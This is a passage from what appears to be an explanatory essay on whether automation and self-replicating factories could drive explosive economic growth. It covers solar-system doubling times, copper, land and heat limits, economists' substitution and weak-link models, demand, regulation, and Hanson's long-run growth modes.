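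Cables, converters, batteries and power lines add much more. So do the factories, and their share rises with the growth rate, because a fast-growing economy has young factories that have not yet made much. If T₀ is the payback time without factories and Q measures the energy tied up in them, the maximum rate λ satisfies

λ(T₀ + λQ) = 1

For a grid with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, T₀ is 10.4 days and Q is 154 days squared. The system then grows at a rate of 0.054 a day and doubles in 13 days. Lags in processing materials and building factories lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

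| Solar system | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories and lags |
|---|---|---|
| On site, daylight only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| On site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, daylight only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The range stays at about ten days to a month with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain. For the long-distance system with batteries, Binder estimates 32 days if factories are as heavy as today's, before accounting for delays.

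Parts of this design exist. Steel towers and aluminium power lines are ordinary products. The design assumes that whole solar panels convert 25 per cent of sunlight to electricity, and laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 per cent, but nobody makes such panels by the square kilometre. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They depend on a catalyst that would have to last a year, but researchers have run it only for hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model to work out the lightest plausible version of each of 36 kinds of factory, and nobody has built these versions.

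The result is also only a bound. It shows that energy doesn't have to prevent a doubling time of a few weeks, if the engineering works. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than plastic film, and Binder thinks they could well take longer to reproduce. Even if energy were free, today's methods of making steel and machine tools would limit the economy's growth to about 1.5 a year.

Physics limits some of these improvements more than others. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice that minimum. An experience curve for the energy used per kilogram of iron can therefore continue for only about one more halving. Most of the gain in Binder's design comes from using less material.

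### Oil, copper, land and heat

Even growth at a constant rate would quickly run into resource limits. Oil reserves would last roughly fifty years at today's rate of use. If use doubled every year, they would last just over five years, and finding ten times as much oil would add only about three more. Carbon dioxide from burning the oil would become a serious problem sooner, which is one reason Binder looks to solar power.

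Metals would last longer. The table compares the copper Binder's solar system would need with the copper geologists have identified. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power.

| Size of the solar system | Doublings from 18 terawatts | Copper needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 terawatts | 0 | 16 million tonnes |
| 100 terawatts | 2.5 | 88 million tonnes |
| 1,000 terawatts | 5.8 | 884 million tonnes |
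| 6,000 terawatts (panels on all land) | 8.4 | 5,269 million tonnes |

Known copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, and wider resources are 1,500 million. By Binder's figures, panels would use up the wider resources after covering a little over a quarter of the land, though he writes that copper would run short only once they covered most of it. The panels would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine before reaching 100 terawatts, but seawater contains more iodine and designers could probably do without caesium.

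Minerals seldom run out suddenly, because poorer ores remain. Miners already process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and if the ore were half as rich, they would have to process twice as much. Binder's baseline calculation included rising mineral and energy costs, which lowered the growth rate by roughly a tenth. He hasn't repeated the calculation for the faster methods.

Land area sets a firmer limit. Solar panels would cover every continent after energy use had doubled between eight and nine times from today's level. By this measure, Forethought's limit of 10¹⁴ robots looks too high. At 100 watts each, the robots alone would need 10,000 terawatts, before counting any power for factories, and that is more than Binder's panels could deliver from all the land on Earth.

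Fusion or fission would avoid the need for land but would add heat. Solar panels add much less, since most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. The Earth radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight it absorbs would warm it by about 0.7 °C, and 10 per cent by about 7 °C, before feedbacks such as melting ice. Energy use would reach the 1 per cent level after six doublings from today and the 10 per cent level after between nine and ten. The surface would already be more than 50 °C hotter by the time people produced significantly more energy than the Earth receives from the sun, which is the point where Forethought puts the danger.

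So an economy on Earth could double every year for about a decade at most before land or heat stopped its energy supply from growing. An economy whose growth rate kept rising would reach the same limit sooner, and might never get near the highest growth rate that the technology allows.

### Flies, rats and algae

Forethought uses animals as a guide to the fastest that self-copying machines could multiply. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days at 29 °C and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a population could double in about a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double their population in about six weeks.

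These examples show that physics permits complicated, mobile things with brains to copy themselves in days or weeks. They are weaker evidence about industry, because neither animal comes close to closure. Laboratory flies eat sugar and protein made by other organisms, just as von Neumann's first machine picked ready-made parts out of the sea around it. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they build themselves from sunlight, air, water and minerals. The fastest can double every couple of hours, but, as Binder notes, algae can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure.

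Animals show that doubling in days or weeks is possible, but they don't set a maximum speed, because evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. A reader raised this objection to Forethought, which calls days or weeks an "upper bound" on the speed of doubling.

### Smaller machines

Small organisms usually reproduce faster than large ones, and the same may be true of machines. The engineer Carl Feynman makes this case in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), which describes an "Autofac", a metal box one metre on each side, full of robot arms and machine tools.

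He starts from an ordinary machine shop, which he estimates would take a machinist about a year to copy. If every tool is a fifth as long and the cutting edges move at the same speed, each cut is a fifth as long and takes a fifth of the time. Working without rest makes the robots four times faster, but their clumsiness halves that speed. The copying time is therefore 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 of a year, or about five weeks. Some of the small machines could later build larger ones.

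A box that uses 3 kilowatts would consume about 2,500 kilowatt-hours to make a 50-kilogram copy of itself in five weeks, roughly fourteen times the energy needed to make the same weight of steel. Some equipment also works less well at small sizes. Small ovens lose heat faster, and small electric motors have to be larger in proportion. Feynman guessed that a steel furnace needs about a cubic metre of molten metal to stay hot.

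The box also can't make everything it needs to copy itself. Each copy needs steel castings from outside, plus about a kilogram of electronics, tool tips and other parts. Feynman's plan reaches a billion boxes in three years. By then, other factories would have had to supply about a million tonnes of these parts.

Nobody has built an Autofac, and Feynman expects the project to take years. A reader described a company that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but they still needed people. The five-week figure depends on the ordinary engineering claim that small tools cut small parts quickly, but it also requires an AI machinist and a complete list of the tools involved, and Feynman admits he may have forgotten some.

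The extreme version would use machines that build with single atoms. In a 1959 speech recounted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that no law of physics forbids this, though nobody had done it. Forethought describes such nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion. Binder expects it to face the same energy limits as other machines if it has to store power overnight and send it across a continent, so doubling would still take weeks. If tiny machines could do all their work where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

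## Scarce inputs, demand and the economists' objections

The argument's fourth premise is that no scarce input stops the process early. Limits on land and heat would still allow eight to ten doublings on Earth. Many economists expect obstacles much sooner, either because people would still have to do some of the work or because nobody would want so many goods.

### When one input stays fixed

Suppose the stock of machines grows and the workforce doesn't. Economists often describe output in such a case with the formula

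Y = (0.3·K^ρ + 0.7·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L are the numbers of machines and workers as multiples of today's, and 0.3 and 0.7 are roughly their shares of income. The most important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ per cent more machines per worker. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the one in the first section, K^0.3 · L^0.7.

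The table gives output, with today's output as 1, if the number of workers never changes.

| Machines compared with today | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 times | 1.42 | 4.0 | 13.7 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 times | 1.43 | 7.9 | 104 | 301 |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, because every product needs some labour and the supply of labour is fixed. At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 1.43 times today's level. If σ is exactly 1, as in the first section, output has no ceiling, but output per machine falls towards zero.

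If σ is above 1, output per machine falls only to a certain floor. At σ = 2 the floor is 9 per cent of today's level. In the first section's example, where capital yields half its value each year and loses 8 per cent to wear, the yield would fall to 4.5 per cent. That is less than the wear, so growth would stop even if owners reinvested everything. In this example σ must be about 3 or higher for the loop to run for ever with a fixed workforce.

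Measured values are much lower. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economist Alwyn Young puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls it an open question whether the relevant elasticity is above or below 1, and expresses doubt that it is a stable number at all. Past estimates describe the machines that firms could buy at the time, such as lathes that need machinists. A robot that could do everything a machinist does would replace the machinist, so the old estimates explain slow growth in the past better than they predict growth with such robots.

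### The AK model

If machines can do every job, labour drops out of the formula and output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Here A is a constant, the yearly output of each unit of capital (b in the first section). Capital grows at the rate sA − d as long as the owners keep reinvesting. Economists call this the AK model. Von Neumann's expanding economy is a version of it with many industries.

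In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond criticises the model for depending on a knife-edge assumption. If output rises with K^0.99 instead of K, growth eventually fades, and if it rises with K^1.01, output becomes infinite at a finite date. He is right about the very long run, but the difference is small over ten doublings of capital, or about a thousandfold increase. With an exponent of 0.95, that increase lowers output per unit of capital by 29 per cent, and with 0.9 it lowers it by half. A fixed input such as land has much the same effect if it earns 5 or 10 per cent of income.

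An input can also lose its importance. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on land during the Industrial Revolution. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarce and raised rents sharply. But rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam power replaced energy that had come from fields and forests.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap machine workers would have to be for explosive growth without any new technology. They keep the formula with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, but let investment buy workers as well as machines. If c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output saved, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when

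c ≤ 150,000 · s^(10/7)

They estimate c at about $15,000, from hardware prices and Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computing power. A saving rate of 20 per cent would then be enough, and many Western countries have reached that rate at some time.

That is less than the third to two-fifths that the input-output estimates imply. Most of the gap seems to come from costs that Erdil and Besiroglu leave out, since their $15,000 covers only computing. Adding a $30,000 robot body for every four workers, as Binder does, raises the cost per worker to $22,500 and the required saving rate to 27 per cent. If 8 per cent of the capital also wears out each year, the rate rises to about a third.

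### Adding ideas

Growth could speed up if some of the output paid for research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AK^β, where A now stands for technology and can grow:

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

I is investment in research. The higher φ is, the faster ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If λ is below 1, doubling research less than doubles the speed of progress, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work.

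In the long run, doubling research multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling research improves technology by about 25 per cent. If β is 1, doubling both capital and research multiplies output by about 2.5, which economists call increasing returns to scale. The larger economy can invest more than twice as much, so its growth rate rises and output follows the hyperbola from the first section.

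This requires λ/φ + β > 1, so with Bloom's figure β has to be above 0.68. Fixed inputs could therefore earn almost a third of income without preventing the acceleration.

Hammond doubts that 0.32 would hold up. Bloom's team measured it while the number of researchers grew slowly, and Hammond expects it to fall towards zero if the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell raises the similar worry that there is a limit to how much engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes, however many of them there are. He adds that the usual model could also be too pessimistic, because much of the loss from adding researchers comes from poor communication between human brains, which larger artificial minds might avoid. Another problem is that companies invent things partly for the temporary monopoly, and they may stop if rivals overtake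 each product within weeks.

Hammond's other objection is that increasing returns in each firm need not produce increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it makes more pizza, but at some point customers want hamburgers, and better pizza ovens don't help with those. According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, which interviewed the economist Basil Halperin, his later work with Davidson and others depends on how far ideas spill over between industries and how quickly each industry runs out of them.

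These objections apply to growth that keeps accelerating. If research added nothing, an automated economy with β = 1 would still grow at a constant rate, and Binder already assumes no research in estimating that each doubling takes about a year. Doubts about how much new ideas can add therefore weaken the physical side of the argument less than they weaken most economic models of AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys those models and concludes that their forecasts depend radically on the assumptions.

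### Hanson's slow and fast modes

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asks what explosive growth would require. He treats growth as a market for investment capital. Technology supplies a list of possible projects, ranked from best to worst, and savers provide capital if the return is high enough to make up for waiting.

Let R be the total return on the worst project that anyone undertakes, and s the share of capital that makes more capital. Total output then grows at the rate sR. Investors keep only a fraction i of the return, because other people copy their ideas or benefit in other ways. Savers want a return equal to their impatience p plus the growth of consumption per head. If population grows at the rate n, these conditions give

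s = i − (p − n)/R

Hanson uses 3 per cent for p and 1.4 per cent for n, and sets i at a half, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

| Return on the worst project (R) | Share of capital making more capital (s) | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 23% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 42% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 46% | 18% |
| 80% | 48% | 38% |

In the slow mode (the top of the table), better projects mainly lead people to save more. In the fast mode, saving is already close to its limit of 50 per cent, and growth rises almost in proportion to R. Hanson estimated that the world's R was about 10 per cent in 1995. From the rise in saving since 1750, he guessed that the world might reach the fast mode around 2150.

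A few brilliant projects would not bring that date forward. Hardly anyone owns the right to a future project, so companies race to be first, and each project starts as soon as its expected return matches the market's. The race uses up the extra profit that waiting would have brought. A technology can raise growth a great deal only if it raises the return on the worst project, which requires improving almost every kind of capital. Hanson wrote that nearly free electricity would not meet this condition, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Computers had not met it either, partly because it took so long to train people who understood both computers and the work they were meant to help with.

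Full automation is a much better candidate, since almost every project needs labour. If it raised R to 60 per cent, roughly the maximum self-reproduction rate for American industry, Hanson's equations would give annual growth of 28 per cent with i at 0.5 and 46 per cent with i at 0.8. Both figures are rough, because nobody knows i, but they are near the threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Hanson reached a similar result in 2001 when he modelled machine intelligence directly, with growth rising from 4.3 per cent a year to around 40 per cent.

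### Tasks that stay with people

The most common objection among economists starts from William Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive, wages rise everywhere, including in jobs where productivity hardly changes. The services those jobs provide become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending. Hammond's example is a barista in Washington, who earns $17.47 an hour plus tips although machines can already pour coffee. The barista's pay depends on what other employers in the city offer.

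If such work is also essential, it limits the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that AI could cause explosive growth by automating the production of goods and ideas, but that a few remaining bottlenecks might prevent it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes their emphasis on full automation to this risk.

Jones and Tonetti have since tried to put numbers on the argument. They divide production into tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, σ is only 0.3, so each task is a weak link. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share h of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

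(1/(1 − h))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs automated (h) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all office work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, infinitely good software would make the United States only about 1 per cent richer, and infinitely productive office work would make it less than 20 per cent richer.

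The formula leaves out one large gain because it holds the output of the other tasks fixed. In reality, many people who lost office jobs would look for other work. If they all moved into manual jobs and were as good at them as the existing workers, the manual workforce would double, and the gain from automating office work would be closer to 50 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the limit when workers can move freely, in which output can rise by a factor of (1/m)^(1/(1 − σ)) if a share m of the tasks is left to people. The paper applies it to research, but the same arithmetic works for goods that people used to make without machines. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the 1/m rule from the section on closure, which gives a 20-fold rise when m is 5 per cent. With the same m and σ = 0.3, the rise is 72-fold.

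In their full model, Jones and Tonetti let workers move and let growth fund further automation. They run it with two rates of progress.

- If machines go on improving as they have in American private business since 1950, growth creeps up to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than on the old trend.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people have to keep some of the essential tasks for ever.

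If some tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. Their examples include calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

The slow scenario is more fragile than it looks. In the middle case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never gets there, the long-run growth rate is

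g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. For private business Φ is 0.95, and with n at 1 per cent the economy slowly approaches growth of 19 per cent a year. If Φ were 0.90 the rate would be 9 per cent, and if it were 0.97 it would be 32 per cent. At 1 or above, growth explodes. Nobody can measure Φ that accurately. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic".

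They also keep investment in physical capital at 20 per cent of GDP throughout. Their economy starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, and 5 per cent of it wears out each year. If such an economy no longer needed workers, reinvestment alone would make it grow by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If the owners reinvested everything, it would grow by 35 per cent a year. The difference between those two rates accounts for most of the gap between this model and Binder's.

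Academic economists do not seem to have replied to Binder directly, so Jones and Tonetti's paper is the closest to a reply. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

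The effect on manufacturing capacity depends on which tasks remain unautomated. Building factories requires people or machines that can rewire a building, but not ones that can run a kindergarten class. Binder argues that the automated economy can grow just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. This seems right, as long as that economy has the land, permits and capital it needs. A shortage of nurses, for example, would hold down GDP but would not reduce steel production.

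Some scarce human work might be harder to separate from the factories. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people's time for directing and checking AI systems will be the bottleneck, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which ones to invert. But much of the checking in a factory is measurement that a machine can do, such as testing whether a shaft fits its bearing. Deciding whether a new chemical plant is safe to switch on is harder to hand over to a machine.

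### Acemoglu's forecast

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects much less from AI. In 2024 he estimated that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, raising productivity by under 1 per cent in total. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for ten years.

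If so, the forecast is compatible with an industrial explosion, because it leaves out the technology that would cause one. It could be a fair estimate of what chatbots add to office work, but it would not help predict what happens once robots can build factories.

Trammell describes another weakness of the method in the Epoch interview. Acemoglu relied on estimates of which tasks a language model can do. Trammell's example is a researcher who has to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could write the email faster, but the researcher would then have to study its wording before the call, so it is quicker to write the email personally. Automating only the email saves no time, even though automating the call as well would save all of it. Forecasts that add up tasks one by one may therefore predict gains too early and then miss how suddenly they arrive.

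### Automation that feeds on data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, June 2026) presents a model in which growth becomes explosive even though every task is a weak link. Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that work produces data as a by-product. For example, recordings of people assembling gearboxes can train robots to do the same work, and the robots' work then produces more data. This data improves machines at the tasks they already do and makes them competitive at new ones.

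With a fixed stock of capital, automation can be quick at first but then slows, with the share of tasks left to people declining as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, reaching 1 per cent would take ten times as long as reaching 10 per cent. People keep the last tasks because machines are still too inefficient at them to be worth the cost.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, output reaches infinity at a finite date when capital can accumulate. This happens even if extra data helps less and less, tasks are strong complements and machines wear out quickly. More capital raises production, which yields more data and better machines, and those machines produce still more capital.

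The result depends on convenient assumptions: data never goes out of date, capital and labour are perfect substitutes in each task, and enough data keeps making machines better at each task, with no fixed ceiling. The last two rule out the permanent human tasks that stop growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. The theorem also leaves out construction lags, land and energy, and it gives no date. It is best read as a reason to doubt that weak links must stay weak for ever, since doing the work generates the data that machines need to take it over.

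### Who would buy it all?

Hammond also doubts that anyone would want so much output. If owners spent all their income on more capital, he argues, production would exceed consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would be like China's ghost cities. Even rich people run out of time to enjoy things. The comedian Jay Leno, for example, owns far more cars than he can drive, which Hammond regards as closer to savings than consumption.

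The objection that demand would run out is not very convincing for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double more than three times before demand for familiar goods ran out. But people also need money to buy the goods, and full automation could take away their wages. A commenter under *The AI industrial explosion* raised this problem, and added that high interest rates could ruin people who had to refinance their debts after losing a job. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes there is no such slump, but notes that it may be what writers on this subject fear most.

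Beyond those doublings, growth continues only if somebody wants more machines for their own sake. Another commenter compared this growth to building factories on an alien planet in a video game, where it doesn't matter whether the local animals want the products. Governments in an arms race could behave like that, and so could people with a grand ideological or religious project. The commenter who had asked about demand reasonably replied that these were very particular scenarios and hardly a normal continuation of today's economy. A lack of demand would probably not stop an industrial explosion in its first years, but a thousandfold expansion would depend on what a few governments and owners were trying to do.

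### Regulation and rivalry

Governments could ban explosive growth in manufacturing capacity or slow it with permits and safety rules. Erdil and Besiroglu count regulation among the most credible reasons to expect no explosion. But they think preventing one would take lasting global cooperation and control over many separate actors as AI gets cheaper to train.

Binder answers that competition undermines restraint. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will be built in a neighboring one. If the United States refuses and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. *The AI industrial explosion* gives an example in which two countries start at the same size and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about 2.2 times as much as the second (e^0.8).

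The example shows why a country might fear falling behind, but not that agreement is impossible. The same numbers give both countries a strong reason to seek an agreement before the race begins. Control would also be easier in the early years, because the supply of advanced chips depends mostly on two companies, TSMC and ASML. It would get harder as more countries built their own supply chains. Binder may therefore be right about the long run but too confident about the first decade.

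Hammond thinks institutions would break under such rapid growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year, but China was catching up from a low base. Hammond compares faster growth to a car accelerating, where a driver can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. He thinks growth of 30 per cent would require violating property rights on a massive scale. New power lines and mines need land that somebody owns, so owners could slow construction considerably in countries where they can go to court.

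### How GDP could lag behind physical output

Even if factories multiplied, GDP might hardly reflect it. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth as an average of the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. When a good becomes abundant, its price falls, and if people don't buy much more of it, its share of spending falls too. Its growth then has less weight in the average, however fast its output grows.

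Suppose households spend 20 per cent of their money on manufactured goods and the rest on services provided by people. Suppose also that output of goods doubles every year, output of services stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

| Year | Output of goods | Share of spending on goods | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 111 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.9% | 118 |
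| 3 | 8 | 3.0% | 121 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.8% | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.02% | 125 |

After ten years, factories make a thousand times as many goods, but GDP is only 25 per cent higher, having grown by less than a tenth of a per cent in the tenth year. Coey (2025) points out that such slow GDP growth doesn't imply an ordinary-looking world. GDP stagnates in this case because the goods have become so plentiful that they are nearly free.

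New products complicate the measurement further. Trammell asks his interviewer to imagine an economy where people can consume only horses. Measured consumption rises without limit as the number of horses does, but most people would still prefer what a middle-class American has today. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technological progress could speed up by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth.

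The table covers only household consumption, but GDP also counts investment. If half of all spending went to new machines, and the number bought doubled every year, those purchases alone would add about 35 percentage points to continuously compounded GDP growth. An economy in the middle of an industrial explosion would be investing on that scale, so its GDP would probably grow very fast. Slow GDP growth is more likely before the automated sector is large enough to affect the total, or after owners lose interest in expanding it.

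## Growth modes in long-run history

World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. There are two main accounts of how growth accelerated to 3 or 4 per cent a year. In the first, history consists of a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate, with jumps from one rate to the next. In the second, growth has sped up continuously because a larger economy produces more ideas. An industrial explosion would be a new mode in the first account and a return to the earlier trend of accelerating growth in the second.

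### How the series is built

Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of world product in ancient times depend mostly on estimates of population. The series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people each living on $400 a year in 1990 prices, for a world product of $1.6 billion.

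Roodman takes his population figures from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often", in a passage that Roodman quotes in a plainer account for Open Philanthropy. Rival estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because demographers have copied and adjusted one another's figures. A database for climate modellers gives a possible error of 100 per cent in 10,000 BC, 75 per cent in AD 1 and 25 per cent in 1700. Genetic evidence is too unreliable to settle the matter, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

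The economist Brad De Long published the first million-year series of world product in 1998. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, income per head was $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he used this relationship to estimate income in earlier times. The method did not work well. By his estimates, income rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while the historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly. De Long also raised total growth between 1800 and 2000 by a factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods.

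### Hanson's sequence of modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in May and December 2000), Robin Hanson, whose model of investment appeared in the previous section, argues for jumps in growth. He uses 54 data points going back to 2 million BC, taken from De Long except for those before 10,000 BC.

Hanson first fitted a sum of four exponential terms, which is the "fast sector in a slow economy" from the first section with four sectors instead of two. Its average error was 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola only two or three, so the sum should fit better anyway.

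One of the four terms doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson could not connect it with any real change in the economy. It seemed to be there only because growth rose more gradually around the Industrial Revolution than a sum of exponentials allows. He therefore tried a formula in which the speed of the transition can vary:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the output of the old mode and the new one. This is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, the same type that combined machines and workers in the previous section. If x grows at the rate g and y at the faster rate h, then C grows at

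(x^a · g + y^a · h)/(x^a + y^a)

which is an average of the two rates that moves towards h as y becomes larger. When a is 1, C is a plain sum. A higher a makes the change more sudden, and an a close to zero draws it out. Growth takes 4.4/(a(h − g)) years to get from one tenth of the way between the two rates to nine tenths.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Largest term from | Doubling time (CES) | Largest term from |
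|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear meaning | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

For the change from hunting to farming, the best value of a is 2.4, and the change takes about 2,400 years, or less than three doublings at farming's rate. For the change to industry, a is 0.094, and the change takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy doublings at industry's rate. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology often spread to farms.

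The 6.3-year doubling time is a projection, because the world economy has never grown that fast. In the CES version, the transition to industry was only half complete in 2020. The fitted curve implies about 2.7-fold growth in world product between 2000 and 2019. Actual growth was 2-fold, or roughly 2.3-fold with De Long's allowance for better goods.

There is very little evidence behind the hunting mode. Hanson assumed about 10,000 people in 2 million BC, but this is a geneticists' estimate of the number who left descendants, and the number alive could have been much higher. His next figure is half a million people around 750,000 BC, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found that Weiss's assumptions about land area and density multiply to 9.65 million. This is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so with the corrected figure, the number of hunters would have fallen between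 the two dates.

### A new mode within a century?

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next transition resembled earlier ones. In the CES version, farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. He added a third ratio by treating the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. Hunting grew about 150 times faster than those brains did. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a new doubling time of 9 to 16 days.

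His published forecasts have varied:

| Source | Doubling time of the next mode |
|---|---|
| *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998 | One month to four years |
| May 2000 version, sum of exponentials | 18 days to four years |
| May 2000 version, CES | 9 to 16 days ("weeks, not years" in the abstract) |
| December 2000 version | "Days, not years" |
| *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006) | 7 to 16 days |
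| *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post | A month or less |

The change from weeks in May 2000 to days in December is mostly wording, since 9 to 16 days can be called either. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a passage from the later text that still gives "roughly two weeks or less". In the December abstract, the record also only "weakly suggests" such a mode.

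The choice of formula is a better reason to distrust the forecast. The sum and the CES version fit the data almost equally well, yet the sum gives a doubling time of up to four years, about ninety times longer than the longest CES figure. The CES forecast also depends heavily on the 6.3-year estimate of industry's doubling time. If that doubling time is instead 15 years, roughly what the world achieved in the twentieth century, industry grew only about 60 times faster than farming, and another 60-fold increase would give a doubling time of three months.

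Hanson also tested his method on data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, so he considers the forecast speeds more reliable than the dates. Because the transition was already well under way in 1900, the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted industry's growth rate from the farming era.

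### Growth that rises with size

The rival account has no separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses De Long's figures without the allowance for better goods, lists the time world product took for each doubling after AD 1. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next took even longer. Until about 1975, this looks like a process in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy.

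Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues proposed such a process for population in their "Doomsday" paper of 1960. They reasoned that people, unlike most animals, can cooperate and copy one another's inventions, so a larger population may grow faster. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the curve they fitted to 24 historical estimates as

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

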